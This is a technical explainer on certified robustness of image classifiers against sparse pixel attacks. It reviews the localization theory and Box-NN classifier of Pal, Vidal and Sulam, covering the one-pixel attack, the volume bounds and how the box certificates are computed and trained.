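# Certified robustness to sparse perturbations through data localization: the work of Ambar Pal, René Vidal and Jeremias Sulam

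## Sparse attacks and what a certificate promises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a program takes in a picture and gives back one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". In most research, the attacker must keep the total change over the whole image tiny. In a sparse attack, the attacker may change only a few pixels, but may set each of them to any value. People can easily recognize a dog in a photograph with three odd dots on it, but neural networks, the models behind most image classifiers, handle such changes much less well.

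In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) worked out what image data must look like for a classifier to withstand sparse attacks. They also built Box-NN, a classifier that gives an image the label of the nearest of many boxes, with a proof for each image of how many pixels can change without altering the prediction.

The work was part of Ambar Pal's doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins University, which ran from 2018 to 2024 under Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal. Sulam (2026), in *Curriculum Vitae*, describes Pal's subject as robust machine learning "via Geometric Properties of Data Distributions", which fits both papers discussed here. Sulam is an associate professor of biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins. Vidal holds a chair at the University of Pennsylvania, and Pal is now an applied scientist at Amazon,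 according to the Vidal Lab's website.

The earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023), appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. It examined a series of theorems suggesting that every classifier must have adversarial examples. It showed that the answer depends on whether the images are concentrated in a very small part of the space of possible images, a property Pal, Sulam and Vidal first called concentration and later localization. That paper measured changes by Euclidean distance, and the preprint of May 2024 extended the question to sparse changes. Pal defended the thesis that July, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the sparse paper the same year with an identical abstract. ML Anthology's index page *Pal, Ambar* lists one later paper by the three, written with Ramchandran Muthukumar for the 2025 CVPR conference,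 on telling safe image corruptions from unsafe ones.

### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017; journal version 2019) showed in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker often needs to change only one pixel.

Their attacker sees only the probabilities that the network assigns to each label. A candidate attack consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The search starts from 400 random candidates. In each round it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, compares each new candidate with its parent, and keeps whichever pushes the network closer to a mistake. It stops after at most 100 rounds. This procedure, called differential evolution, needs no gradients, so it also works on models whose outputs do not vary smoothly with their inputs.

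Su and colleagues tested the one-pixel attack on three common types of network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. On a noisy version of the test set from the competition site Kaggle, the attack succeeded on between 63.53% and 72.85% of images, depending on the network. On the original test set, the range was 22.60% to 35.20%. These lower figures are still high, and they are the better guide because they cover only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, while the Kaggle figures include images it had already misclassified. The attack also fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 16.04% of 150 larger photographs from ImageNet, at 227 × 227 pixels.

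Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against one of the networks on the Kaggle images from 68.71% to 86.53%. Su and colleagues also cite an earlier attack that altered about 33 of an image's 1,024 pixels and succeeded 97.89% of the time. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites later work on digital pathology images and facial-expression recognition, among other targets.

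### Why a few pixels are a different problem

To reason about all sparse attacks at once, one has to write down exactly what the attacker may do. Treat a grey image as a list x of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one per pixel. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, n is 784. The ℓ0 distance between two images, written ‖x − x′‖₀, is the number of pixels in which they differ, whatever the size of each difference. An attacker with a budget of ε pixels may replace x with any x′ that satisfies

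‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ ε, with every entry of x′ in [0, 1].

Restricting values to [0, 1] loses no generality, because a classifier can always clip values outside that range before processing the image. Colour images also need a convention for counting altered pixels, since each pixel holds several numbers. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts a pixel once, however many of its colour values the attacker alters.

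Most work on adversarial examples uses a different distance, such as the ℓ2 or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ2 and ℓ0 distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28 and an ℓ0 distance of 784, the largest possible. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by either measure. A defense built for one kind of change therefore may not help with the other. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) similarly notes that some networks that are vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist the one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

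The sets of images that the two kinds of attack can reach also have different shapes. The images within a small Euclidean distance of x form a ball around it. The images within reach of a one-pixel attack form a set of lines through x, one for each pixel. With two pixels, the lines become planes. These lines and planes are thin slices of the space, but they extend as far as the pixel range allows.

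For their proofs in the 2023 paper, Pal and colleagues assumed that the data lie well inside the domain, so that no permitted change could move an image outside it. No such assumption can hold for sparse attacks, because setting any one pixel to 1 already puts the image on the boundary of [0, 1]ⁿ. The Euclidean argument therefore fails at its first step, and the 2024 paper needed a different one.

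Another difficulty is the number of possible attacks. Image files usually store 256 grey levels, so a 28 × 28 digit has 784 × 255 = 199,920 one-pixel variants, and a computer can run a classifier on all of them. With two pixels there are 306,936 pairs and about 20 billion variants. With five, as Deng and colleagues note, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels, even before counting the choices of grey level. These are too many to test one by one, so any guarantee against five-pixel attacks has to come from an argument that covers huge numbers of them together.

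### From surviving attacks to proof

Without such an argument, a defender can only run known attacks and count how many succeed. Defenses supported only by this kind of evidence are called empirical, and many looked good until someone designed an attack specifically against them. According to Pal and colleagues, the standard remedy, adversarial training (adding attacked images to the training data), seems not to work well against sparse attacks.

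A successful attack proves that a network can be fooled on that image, but a failed attack may only have been too weak. In the one-pixel experiments on the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues also tried picking pixels and colours at random. This fooled a network called VGG16 15.57% of the time, while differential evolution fooled it 63.53% of the time. Anyone who had tested VGG16 with random pixels alone would have thought it about four times as hard to fool as it appeared under differential evolution. Even 63.53% is only a lower bound, since a better search might find more successful attacks.

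A certified defense replaces testing with a proof. For each image, it gives a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker must change to alter the prediction. If that bound is six, the certificate covers every attack on five pixels or fewer, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The bound is much higher for some images than for others.

Some certificates, including Box-NN's, are deterministic. They always hold, and the same image and classifier always yield the same number. Others hold only with a stated confidence. Randomized ablation, an older method, takes a vote over copies of the image that each have most pixels hidden at random. There are too many possible copies to count every vote, so the program estimates the result from a sample, and the estimate is occasionally wrong. The certificate therefore holds with confidence 1 − α, where the user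 picks α. Pal and colleagues set it to 0.05 in their comparisons. Over a test set of 10,000 images, that would allow up to 500 false certificates on average, though the real number may well be far lower because 5% is only an upper limit.

Even a deterministic certificate covers less than the word "guarantee" may suggest, because it applies only to changes in at most a fixed number of pixels. Slightly brightening a whole digit changes nearly all of its pixels, so the new image falls outside any sparse certificate of practical size, although a person would hardly see the difference. Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves become a security risk, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for comparing certification schemes.

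A certificate shows only that the predicted label will not change under the allowed perturbations, so an incorrect prediction can also be certified.

### Reading the measures off ten images

For that reason, researchers judge a classifier by more than its certificates. They mainly use three measures, and a small invented example shows how these relate. Suppose a classifier has labelled ten test images. The third column gives the number of changed pixels that each certificate covers. The last column gives the true breaking point, the smallest number of changed pixels that results in a wrong label. In practice, nobody knows these values for large budgets.

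| Image | Label correct? | Changed pixels covered by the certificate | True breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 12 | 20 |
| B | yes | 9 | 14 |
| C | yes | 8 | 9 |
| D | yes | 6 | 11 |
| E | yes | 5 | 8 |
| F | yes | 3 | 7 |
| G | yes | 2 | 3 |
| H | yes | 0 | 2 |
| I | no | 7 | 0 |
| J | no | 1 | 0 |

Robust risk is the probability that an input drawn from the data can be misclassified after a perturbation of size at most ε, including size zero. In symbols, for a classifier f and an image x with true label y,

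R(f, ε) = P(there is some x̄ with ‖x − x̄‖₀ ≤ ε and f(x̄) ≠ y).

"Including size zero" means that an image the classifier already misclassifies counts as a failure at every ε, which is why I and J have a breaking point of 0. At ε = 5, G, H, I and J fail, so the robust risk on these ten images is 40%. At ε = 0, only I and J fail, and the risk of 20% is the ordinary error rate. Robust risk is defined as a probability over all the inputs the classifier might receive. A test set gives an estimate of that probability, and ten images would give only a very rough estimate.

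Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certificate covering ε changed pixels. Computing it doesn't require the last column. At ε = 5, images A to E qualify, so certified accuracy is 50%. Image I doesn't count, even though its certificate covers seven pixels, because it is misclassified.

The classifier withstands every five-pixel attack on six of the ten images, but it has proofs for only five of them. The exception is image F, where the prediction would survive any change to six pixels but the certificate covers only three. With deterministic certificates, certified accuracy on a test set can fall short of the true robust accuracy but can never exceed it. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean either that the classifier is fragile or that it is robust but its certificates are loose. Running attacks helps distinguish the two, because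 each successful attack puts an upper limit on the smallest number of pixels that can change the prediction, while the certificate puts a lower limit on it.

The median certified radius is the largest ε at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. Here it is 5, because image E is no longer certified at ε = 6 and certified accuracy falls to 40%. Papers on sparse attacks often compare methods by this number, which is convenient but leaves out much of the curve. The median would be 5 whether the certificate for image A covered 11 pixels or 19. It would also stay at 5 if the classifier got image J right with a certificate for one pixel, although its ordinary accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%.

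A better classifier or a tighter proof can improve all of these numbers, but the data limit how far. For example, two classes could be equally common, with every image in one having an equally likely partner in the other that differs from it in a single pixel. Whatever label a classifier gives to an image in such a pair, that label is wrong for one of the two partners, and an attacker can produce the mistake by changing at most one pixel. Every classifier for these data therefore has a robust risk of at least 50% at ε = 1.

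## When the data allow a robust classifier

Paired images like these are an extreme case, but several theorems lead to similar conclusions for much more ordinary data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved one that covers sparse attacks, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

The cube [0, 1]ⁿ of all possible grey images has a total volume of 1, and a classifier divides it into regions, one for each label. Take a class whose region fills at most half of the cube, and draw an image at random from that class. With probability at least

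1 − β exp(−ε²/n),

the classifier either mislabels the image already or will do so after an attacker changes at most ε well-chosen pixels. The number β is twice the peak density of the class, meaning twice the highest value that its probability density takes anywhere in the cube. If a class spreads evenly over the whole cube, its density is 1 everywhere and β is 2. For images the size of MNIST digits (n = 784), the bound then reaches 92% at ε = 50.

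The bound requires that the classifier's region for a class fill no more than half of the cube. Pal and colleagues mistakenly restate this in the 2024 paper as a condition on how common the class is. At most one region can fill more than half of the cube, so the bound applies to every class except perhaps one.

The theorem uses a property of high-dimensional cubes. In 784 dimensions, any region that fills at least half the cube lies within 50 pixel changes of at least 92% of it, whatever the region's shape. If a class's region fills at most half the cube, the rest fills at least half, so few points in the cube are far enough from the rest to be safe. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarizes related results for spheres, balls and cubes, also for evenly spread points.

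As Shafahi and colleagues pointed out, real images do not spread evenly, and a large β can make their bound negative and therefore uninformative. Neighbouring pixels in MNIST digits are so strongly correlated that the digits occupy a small part of the cube. CIFAR-10 photographs vary more. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST to 56 × 56 pixels, giving it about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10, networks were still far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 with Euclidean attacks.

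If the images lie on a surface with no volume, the density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to every pixel, which gives the data some volume, and then attacking the noisy images. This doesn't work for sparse attacks, because the noise alone changes every pixel. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, since the answer depends on the data, the distance and the attacker's strength.

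### What Euclidean robustness implies

In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal reversed the question and asked what the existence of a robust classifier implies about the data. People recognize natural photographs despite small changes, so at least one robust classifier for such images seems to exist.

For Euclidean attacks of size ε, Pal and colleagues proved that if a classifier has robust risk at most δ, at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region where the classifier predicts that class.

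In their setting, the domain is a ball of radius 1. Let A⁻ be the set of points in A whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely in A. The robustly classified images of the class are all in A⁻. Adding a ball of radius ε to A⁻ gives a set that still fits inside A, and the Brunn-Minkowski theorem gives a lower limit on the volume of such a sum:

Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + ε Vol(unit ball)^(1/n).

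Since A lies in the unit ball, the last term is at least ε Vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nε) Vol(A). With n = 784 and ε = 0.1, exp(−nε) is about 10⁻³⁴.

That number is tiny largely because of the assumption that no permitted change takes an image outside the domain. Whether or not a robust classifier exists, this assumption confines the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is (1 − ε)ⁿ times that of the domain. The classifier's robustness only replaces the volume of the domain with the volume of A in this bound. If two classes split the domain evenly, the bound improves by a factor of two.

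The 2023 paper also builds a classifier for one kind of concentrated data, images near a few low-dimensional linear subspaces. It approximates a new image by a combination of a few training images and predicts the most common label among the training images that this optimization selects. The selection stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the new image, so the prediction is certified not to change there. The polyhedron can extend much further in some directions than in others. On MNIST, Pal and colleagues compared this method with Gaussian smoothing, a vote over copies of the image with random noise added to every pixel. With images scaled to length 1, smoothing's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at a Euclidean distance of about 0.06. Attacks confined to the polyhedra pushed the smoothed classifier's measured accuracy below 10% at about 0.4, while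 the subspace classifier stayed at about 97%. The comparison covered 100 test images and favoured the subspace classifier, because its predictions cannot change inside its own polyhedra. The smoothing was also untuned and used only 100 noisy copies to compute each certificate. Attacks outside the polyhedra did fool the subspace classifier, and Pal and colleagues present the two methods as complementary.

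### Localization and sparse attacks

For the 2024 paper, Pal and colleagues restated the volume property in a form that suits both kinds of attack. A distribution q is (C, ε, δ)-localized if there is a set S with

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C exp(−ε).

The new name avoids confusion with the older idea of concentration of measure. A distribution has that property if any set with at least half of the probability grows to contain nearly all of it when we add the points within a short distance. The uniform distribution on the cube [0, a]ⁿ has this property to the same degree for every a, because shrinking a cube does not change ℓ0 distances, but its localization depends on a. With a = 1, the distribution fills the whole domain and isn't localized in any useful sense. With a = 0.5 and n = 784, all of its probability lies in a volume of about 10⁻²³⁶.

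The 2024 paper's first theorem shows that robustness to sparse attacks implies localization. Suppose a classifier has robust risk at most δ against changes to ε pixels. This risk is an average over the classes, weighted by how common each is, so at least one class k has a risk of at most δ. Let A be the region where the classifier predicts k, and let B be the rest of the cube. An image of class k is unsafe if it is in B or if changing at most ε pixels can move it there. Let S be the set of safe points, which are more than ε pixels away from B. The unsafe points have probability at most δ under q_k, so q_k(S) ≥ 1 − δ.

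To show that S is small, Pal and colleagues use an inequality from Talagrand's *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (1995). Write dist(x, B) for the smallest number of pixels that must change to take x into B. Then for any set B of positive volume,

Vol{x : dist(x, B) ≥ t} ≤ exp(−t²/n) / Vol(B).

Talagrand shows by induction on the dimension that the average of exp(s · dist(x, B)) over the cube is at most exp(s²n/4) / Vol(B). The exponential is at least exp(st) at every point at distance t or more from B, so the set of such points has volume at most exp(s²n/4 − st) / Vol(B). Setting s = 2t/n gives the inequality.

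Every point of S is at least ε pixels from B, so putting t = ε yields

Vol(S) ≤ C exp(−ε²/n), where C = 1 / (1 − Vol(A)).

The class is therefore (C, ε²/n, δ)-localized. If all K classes are equally common, each class's own risk is at most Kδ, so the same argument applies to every class with Kδ in place of δ.

Shafahi and colleagues use the same inequality. They multiply the volume of S by the peak density to get an upper bound on the probability of S. Pal and colleagues instead start from the probability of S and draw a conclusion about its volume.

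### How strong the volume bound is

This proof needs no assumption about the boundary, but the exponent is much weaker than in the Euclidean theorem. For n = 784, the factor exp(−ε²/n) is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 100 but 0.81 at ε = 13, the median certified radius that Pal and colleagues report for Box-NN on MNIST.

The theorem adds even less than the figure of 0.81 suggests, because the safe set S lies inside A and so its volume cannot exceed Vol(A). The theorem gives a tighter bound than Vol(A) only when exp(−ε²/n) is smaller than Vol(A) × (1 − Vol(A)), which is at most 1/4. For n = 784, that requires ε to be at least 33. Talagrand also gives a sharper inequality, which lowers the bound at 100 pixels by a factor of about 300 when B fills half of the cube, but it does not change the 33-pixel threshold.

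A simple example shows that the conclusion is false at 13 pixels, so no better proof could establish it. Suppose one class is spread evenly over all images with at least 406 of their 784 pixels brighter than 0.5, and another over all images with at most 378 such pixels. A classifier that checks whether most pixels are brighter than 0.5 still labels every image in both classes correctly after any change to 13 pixels, yet each class fills about a sixth of the cube.

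Pal and colleagues apply the theorem to ImageNet. They infer that ImageNet is localized because people still recognize its photographs after a few pixels change, though they note that nobody knows the values of C, ε and δ. For a 224 × 224 image, the exponential factor is 0.998 at ε = 10, and the theorem gives no information about volume until ε reaches about 264. Natural photographs surely occupy a minute part of the cube, since random pixels almost never look like a photograph, but robustness to a few changed pixels is hardly evidence of this.

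### Separation

Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. If two equally common classes are both uniform on the cube [0, 0.1]⁷⁸⁴, each lies in a volume of 10⁻⁷⁸⁴, but no classifier can tell them apart better than chance.

The 2024 paper therefore uses a stronger condition, which works for any distance. The data are (ε, δ, γ)-strongly localized if each class k has a set S_k that meets two requirements:

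- The class puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on S_k.
- The class puts at most γ of its probability on points within 2ε of any other class's set.

Pal and colleagues prove that, under this condition, some classifier has robust risk at most δ + γ. To construct it, they expand each S_k to include all points within ε of S_k. The classifier predicts k at points that lie only in the expanded S_k, and may give any label elsewhere.

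Suppose an image x of class k lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from every other class's set. An attacker who moves x by at most ε stays inside the expanded S_k. The attacked image cannot be within ε of another class's set, because x would then be within 2ε of that set. The classifier therefore still predicts k. An image of class k fails these conditions only if it lies outside S_k, which has probability at most δ, or within 2ε of another class's set, which has probability at most γ.

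This argument does not depend on the volume of the sets. The bright and dark classes above each fill a sixth of the cube, but they are strongly localized with ε = 13 and δ = γ = 0 because any bright image differs from any dark one in at least 28 pixels. Pal and colleagues conclude that localization "characterizes" the existence of a robust classifier, but the sufficiency part of that claim concerns the separation between classes.

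Separation is also close to necessary, which Pal and colleagues do not state but a short argument shows. Suppose the K classes are equally common and a classifier has robust risk δ at ε pixels. Let S_k now be the set of images that keep the label k under every change to at most ε pixels. Each class k has at least 1 − Kδ of its probability on S_k. If an image in S₁ and an image in S₂ differed in 2ε pixels or fewer, copying half of the differing pixels (rounded up if necessary) from the second into the first would give an image within ε pixels of both. The classifier would have to give this image both labels, which is impossible. The sets therefore lie more than 2ε pixels apart, and the data are (ε, Kδ, Kδ)-strongly localized. The theorem then guarantees a classifier with risk at most 2Kδ, so the two directions agree exactly if δ is zero and otherwise differ by a factor of 2K.

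The midpoint argument also shows that a separation of ε is not always enough for a robust classifier. In the 2023 paper, Pal and colleagues had hoped that a different construction might need only ε instead of 2ε. Suppose each of two equally common classes consists of a single image, and the two images differ in two pixels. Their separation exceeds ε = 1, but an attacker who changes one pixel can turn either into the same midpoint, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 50%. The same holds for Euclidean attacks, with the midpoint on the straight line between the images.

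### Are real image classes separated?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gaps between classes in four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ distance (the largest change in any single pixel). The closest pair of MNIST training images with different labels was 0.737 apart, while attacks in such experiments typically have size 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.212 and 0.031. In all four datasets the gap was more than twice the usual attack size, after they removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from two of them. Yang and colleagues also proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever there is such a gap, again without any condition on volume.

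*OCCAM* (2024) reports similar gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, using several distances and features computed by neural networks. The 2023 paper by Pal and colleagues uses Euclidean distance in a comparable calculation for the CIFAR-10 test set.

We can learn little about sparse attacks from these measurements. An ℓ∞ gap of 0.737 means that two digits differ by at least that much in some pixel, and an attacker who can set pixels freely might need to change only that one. Measuring ℓ0 distances between the available photographs would not be enough either. Two photographs of different scenes usually differ in nearly every pixel, even if both show cats, so the gaps would look large. But strong localization concerns sets that contain nearly all future images of a class, and those sets may be much closer together than the images in any sample.

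### Two cubes

With invented data, one can check everything exactly. Pal and colleagues use two small cubes to illustrate how data can avoid the impossibility result, but one of the cubes lies outside the domain [0, 1]ⁿ. A similar example inside the domain has two equally common classes of 784-pixel images, one uniform on [0, 0.3]⁷⁸⁴ and the other uniform on [0.7, 1]⁷⁸⁴.

Each class occupies a volume of 0.3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁴¹⁰, so its density is about 10⁴¹⁰. The impossibility bound becomes 1 − 2 × 10⁴¹⁰ × exp(−ε²/784). Even at ε = 784, when the attacker may replace the entire image, the exponential is about 10⁻³⁴⁰, and the bound is still far below zero.

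Images from different classes differ in all 784 pixels. Strong localization with δ = γ = 0 requires 2ε < 784, which ε = 391 satisfies, so some classifier withstands any change to up to 391 pixels. One such classifier assigns each image to the cube whose range contains more of its pixel values. An attacked dark image still has at least 393 pixels in the dark range. By changing 392 pixels, an attacker can make an image half dark and half bright, and every classifier then has a robust risk of at least 50%.

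The result changes if the second class keeps its first pixel in [0.7, 1] but has all the others in [0, 0.3]. Each class still has a volume of about 10⁻⁴¹⁰, and a classifier that uses only the first pixel makes no mistakes on unaltered images. But the images now form pairs that differ in only one pixel, like those described earlier, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 50% at ε = 1.

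## Building and certifying the box classifier

The classifier in the strong-localization proof predicts class k for images within ε pixels of the set S_k. Running it requires finding how many pixels separate an image from a set that could have any shape, which can take far too much computation. Pal and colleagues therefore replace the sets with boxes and explain the idea with three-pixel images.

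### From irregular regions to boxes

A three-pixel image is a point in a cube. Suppose all cat images lie in an irregular blob in the cube, and all dog images lie in a blob elsewhere. A one-pixel attack moves an image parallel to one of the cube's edges, so the images within one pixel of the cat blob form three bars that cross at the blob and extend to the cube's faces.

These bars have irregular cross-sections, so Pal and colleagues enclose the blob in an axis-aligned box, whose faces are parallel to the cube's. The box consists of one interval per pixel, and it contains an image if each pixel value lies in that pixel's interval. The bars around the box are rectangular and contain the irregular ones, and a program needs only a few comparisons to check whether an image is in them. A classifier can predict "cat" in the bars around the cat box and "dog" in the bars around the dog box. If the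 two sets of bars do not meet, no one-pixel attack on an image in either box can succeed.

For this example, Pal and colleagues assume only that neither class has any probability within one pixel of the other's set. But their theorem requires a gap of more than two pixels when ε = 1, so the cat and dog images would have to differ in all three pixels.

Boxes can also lose much of the separation between classes. Suppose one class consists of 784-pixel images in a uniform grey of any brightness from 0 to 1. In the other class, the left half of each image has brightness t and the right half 1 − t, where t is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. A uniform image can match only one half of a split image, so images from different classes differ in at least 392 pixels, and some classifier withstands any change to 195 pixels. But in both classes each pixel takes values from 0 up to 1, so the smallest box around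 either class is the whole cube, and one box per class cannot tell the classes apart.

Using more boxes solves the problem here. If we cut the brightness range into steps of 0.1, ten boxes cover the uniform images and eight cover the split ones, and boxes from different classes are again at least 392 pixels apart. Real classes may need far more boxes.

### The distance to a box

Let a box B have the interval [a_i, b_i] for pixel i. Lemma 4.1 of the 2024 paper gives dist(x, B), the smallest number of pixels that must change to take x into B, in closed form:

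dist(x, B) = the number of pixels i for which x_i lies outside [a_i, b_i].

Every image in B has all of its values inside the intervals, so it differs from x in each pixel where x is outside. The distance is therefore at least the number of such pixels. It is exactly that number, because setting each of those pixels to a_i and leaving the rest unchanged produces an image in B.

For a box with the intervals [0.2, 0.4], [0.5, 0.9] and [0, 0.1], the image (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) has distance 2 because its second and third values lie outside their intervals. How far outside they are doesn't matter.

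The proof works because each pixel has its own interval. In a tilted box, the values that one pixel may take would depend on the others, so we could no longer find the distance by checking pixels one at a time.

Box-NN stores M labeled boxes, usually several per label. It gives an image the label of the nearest box in ℓ0 distance. This also produces a reasonable prediction for images far from every box, where the classifier built from bars would have to return a fixed answer.

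Classifying by the nearest box dates back at least to Salzberg (1991), whose *A Nearest Hyperrectangle Learning Method* reported excellent accuracy on data about breast cancer, iris flowers and survival after heart attacks. *An Experimental Comparison of the Nearest-Neighbor and Nearest-Hyperrectangle Algorithms* found that an implementation of Salzberg's theory did significantly worse than a vote among the nearest training examples in 9 of 11 domains, although modifications improved it substantially. Both studies measured accuracy without an attacker.

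### The certificate

For an image x, let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. The margin is d₂ − d₁. By Theorem 4.2, changing fewer than margin/2 pixels does not change the prediction.

Suppose an attacker changes t pixels and turns x into x′. Let y be an image in the nearest box that differs from x in d₁ pixels. By the triangle inequality,

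‖x′ − y‖₀ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖₀ + ‖x − y‖₀ = t + d₁,

so x′ is at most d₁ + t pixels from a box with the original label. Now let z be any image in a box with another label. It differs from x in at least d₂ pixels, so

d₂ ≤ ‖x − z‖₀ ≤ t + ‖x′ − z‖₀,

and x′ is at least d₂ − t pixels from every such box. The original label keeps a lead of at least

(d₂ − t) − (d₁ + t) = margin − 2t,

which is positive as long as t is less than margin/2.

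To compute the certificate, a program checks each of the image's n pixels against M boxes, which takes on the order of nM operations. These checks give the distances to the boxes, which the program already needs to classify the image, and it draws no random samples. With 4,000 boxes, an MNIST digit would require about 3.1 million interval checks, which is little work for a modern computer.

Researchers had already proved similar results for nearest-prototype classifiers, which store labelled example points instead of boxes. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved that the margin gives a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. Their proof covers distances that double when every difference doubles, which excludes the ℓ0 distance because it ignores the size of the differences.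 Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, removed this condition and obtained the half-margin bound from the triangle inequality alone. If we treat every point in a box as a prototype, their argument also proves Theorem 4.2. The preprint on Box-NN cites neither paper. Its own contribution is to combine boxes with the ℓ0 distance, which makes the margin easy to compute for a classifier that can store whole regions.

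### Counting the certified pixels

Suppose an image is 3 pixels from its nearest box and 12 from the nearest box with another label. The margin is 9 and half of that is 4.5, so the certificate covers changes to 4 pixels.

If the distances are 3 and 11, the margin is 8 and half of it is 4. The theorem requires fewer than four changes, so the certificate covers up to three. Four changes could bring both distances to 7, and the prediction would then depend on how the program breaks ties.

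Pal and colleagues do not apply the strict inequality consistently. Their formula for certified accuracy counts a correctly classified image at radius ε if margin/2 is at least ε. The image with distances 3 and 11 therefore counts as robust to four changed pixels, although the theorem proves only three. The mistake is easy to make because an attacker must change at least four pixels to succeed.

If the experiments followed the printed formula, the certified radius is one pixel too large for every correctly classified image with a positive even margin. Images with odd margins are unaffected. A reported median certified radius could therefore be one pixel too high, depending on how many test images have a margin of exactly twice that median.

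### Why the true breaking point may be higher

The proof allows for the worst case, in which each changed pixel moves the image one step away from the nearest box and one step closer to the other. To do both, a pixel must change from a value in only the nearest box's interval to a value in only the other box's interval.

The attacker has no such opportunity at many pixels. Nearly all MNIST images are black near the edges, so boxes for different digits may well have the same interval there. Changing a black edge pixel to white moves it outside both intervals, which increases both distances by one and leaves the margin unchanged. If the other box's interval lies entirely within the nearest box's, the attacker can reduce the margin by at most one at that pixel.

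In the earlier example with distances 3 and 12, suppose that only two pixels allow a double shift. Changing both reduces the margin from 9 to 5. Each further change reduces it by at most one, so the attacker needs at least five more to reach a tie, or seven in all. Against this other box, the image is safe from any change to six pixels, but Theorem 4.2 certifies only four.

The certificate could account for how many pixels allow a double shift with little extra computation, although Pal and colleagues do not do so. For each box with another label, let g be its distance minus d₁, and let D be the number of pixels that allow a double shift between that box and the nearest one. An attacker needs at least g/2 changes if g is at most 2D, and at least g − D changes otherwise. The smallest of these numbers over all boxes with other labels, rounded up, is a lower bound. It is never worse than the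 one from Theorem 4.2, and computing it still takes on the order of nM operations. The bound could still be loose, because a successful attack must also bring the input closer to a box with another label than to every other box with the original label.

Voráček and Hein found that the half-margin bound can be very loose for Euclidean distance. Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% of the MNIST test images against attacks of size 1.58 for their prototype classifier. An exact calculation for the same classifier gave 67.1%. On Voráček and Hein's own classifier, the half-margin bound averaged 0.39, while the exact distance to a misclassification averaged 1.99. The Euclidean bound is exact only when the attacker can move straight away from one prototype and straight towards the other, which is rare. These figures do not apply to Box-NN, and Pal and colleagues do not compare its certificates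 with the smallest perturbations that change its predictions.

### Learning the boxes

Training aims to place the boxes so that as many images as possible are correctly classified with a large certificate. Pal and colleagues use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every interval endpoint slightly in the direction that improves a score. Certified accuracy is a poor score because it counts images, and a tiny movement of an endpoint usually leaves the count unchanged, which provides no direction for the adjustment. Most of the training procedure consists of replacing such counts with quantities that change gradually.

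The program first draws M training images at random and puts a box around each, extending 0.1 above and below each pixel value, so the boxes start in parts of the cube that contain real images. Each box takes the label of its image.

Certified accuracy depends on the radius ε, and choosing one value would ignore improvements at all the others, so Pal and colleagues add up certified accuracy over all radii. An image with a certificate C counts only at radii from 0 to C, so it contributes C to the total. The score is then the average certificate, with misclassified images counted as zero.

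The certificate depends on only two boxes, the nearest one and the nearest with another label. With an ordinary minimum, each training image would therefore adjust only two boxes, and learning would be extremely slow. Pal and colleagues use a soft minimum instead, which is a weighted average of the distances c₁, …, c_M:

soft minimum = Σ c_m exp(−τ c_m) / Σ exp(−τ c_m).

Small distances get most of the weight, but every box has some influence. For the distances 3, 5 and 12, the soft minimum is 3.24 when τ = 1. At τ = 0 it is the average, 6.67, and as τ grows it approaches the true minimum, 3. Pal and colleagues describe this step as crucial to the method's performance.

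Another problem was that, for many images, a few faraway boxes contributed so much to the score that the remaining boxes learned slowly. Pal and colleagues therefore clip the margin at 50, so larger margins count as 50.

The distances are themselves counts of pixels outside their intervals, and again a small movement of an endpoint rarely alters them. During training, the program replaces each pixel's contribution of 0 or 1 with

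max(a_i − x_i, 0) + max(x_i − b_i, 0),

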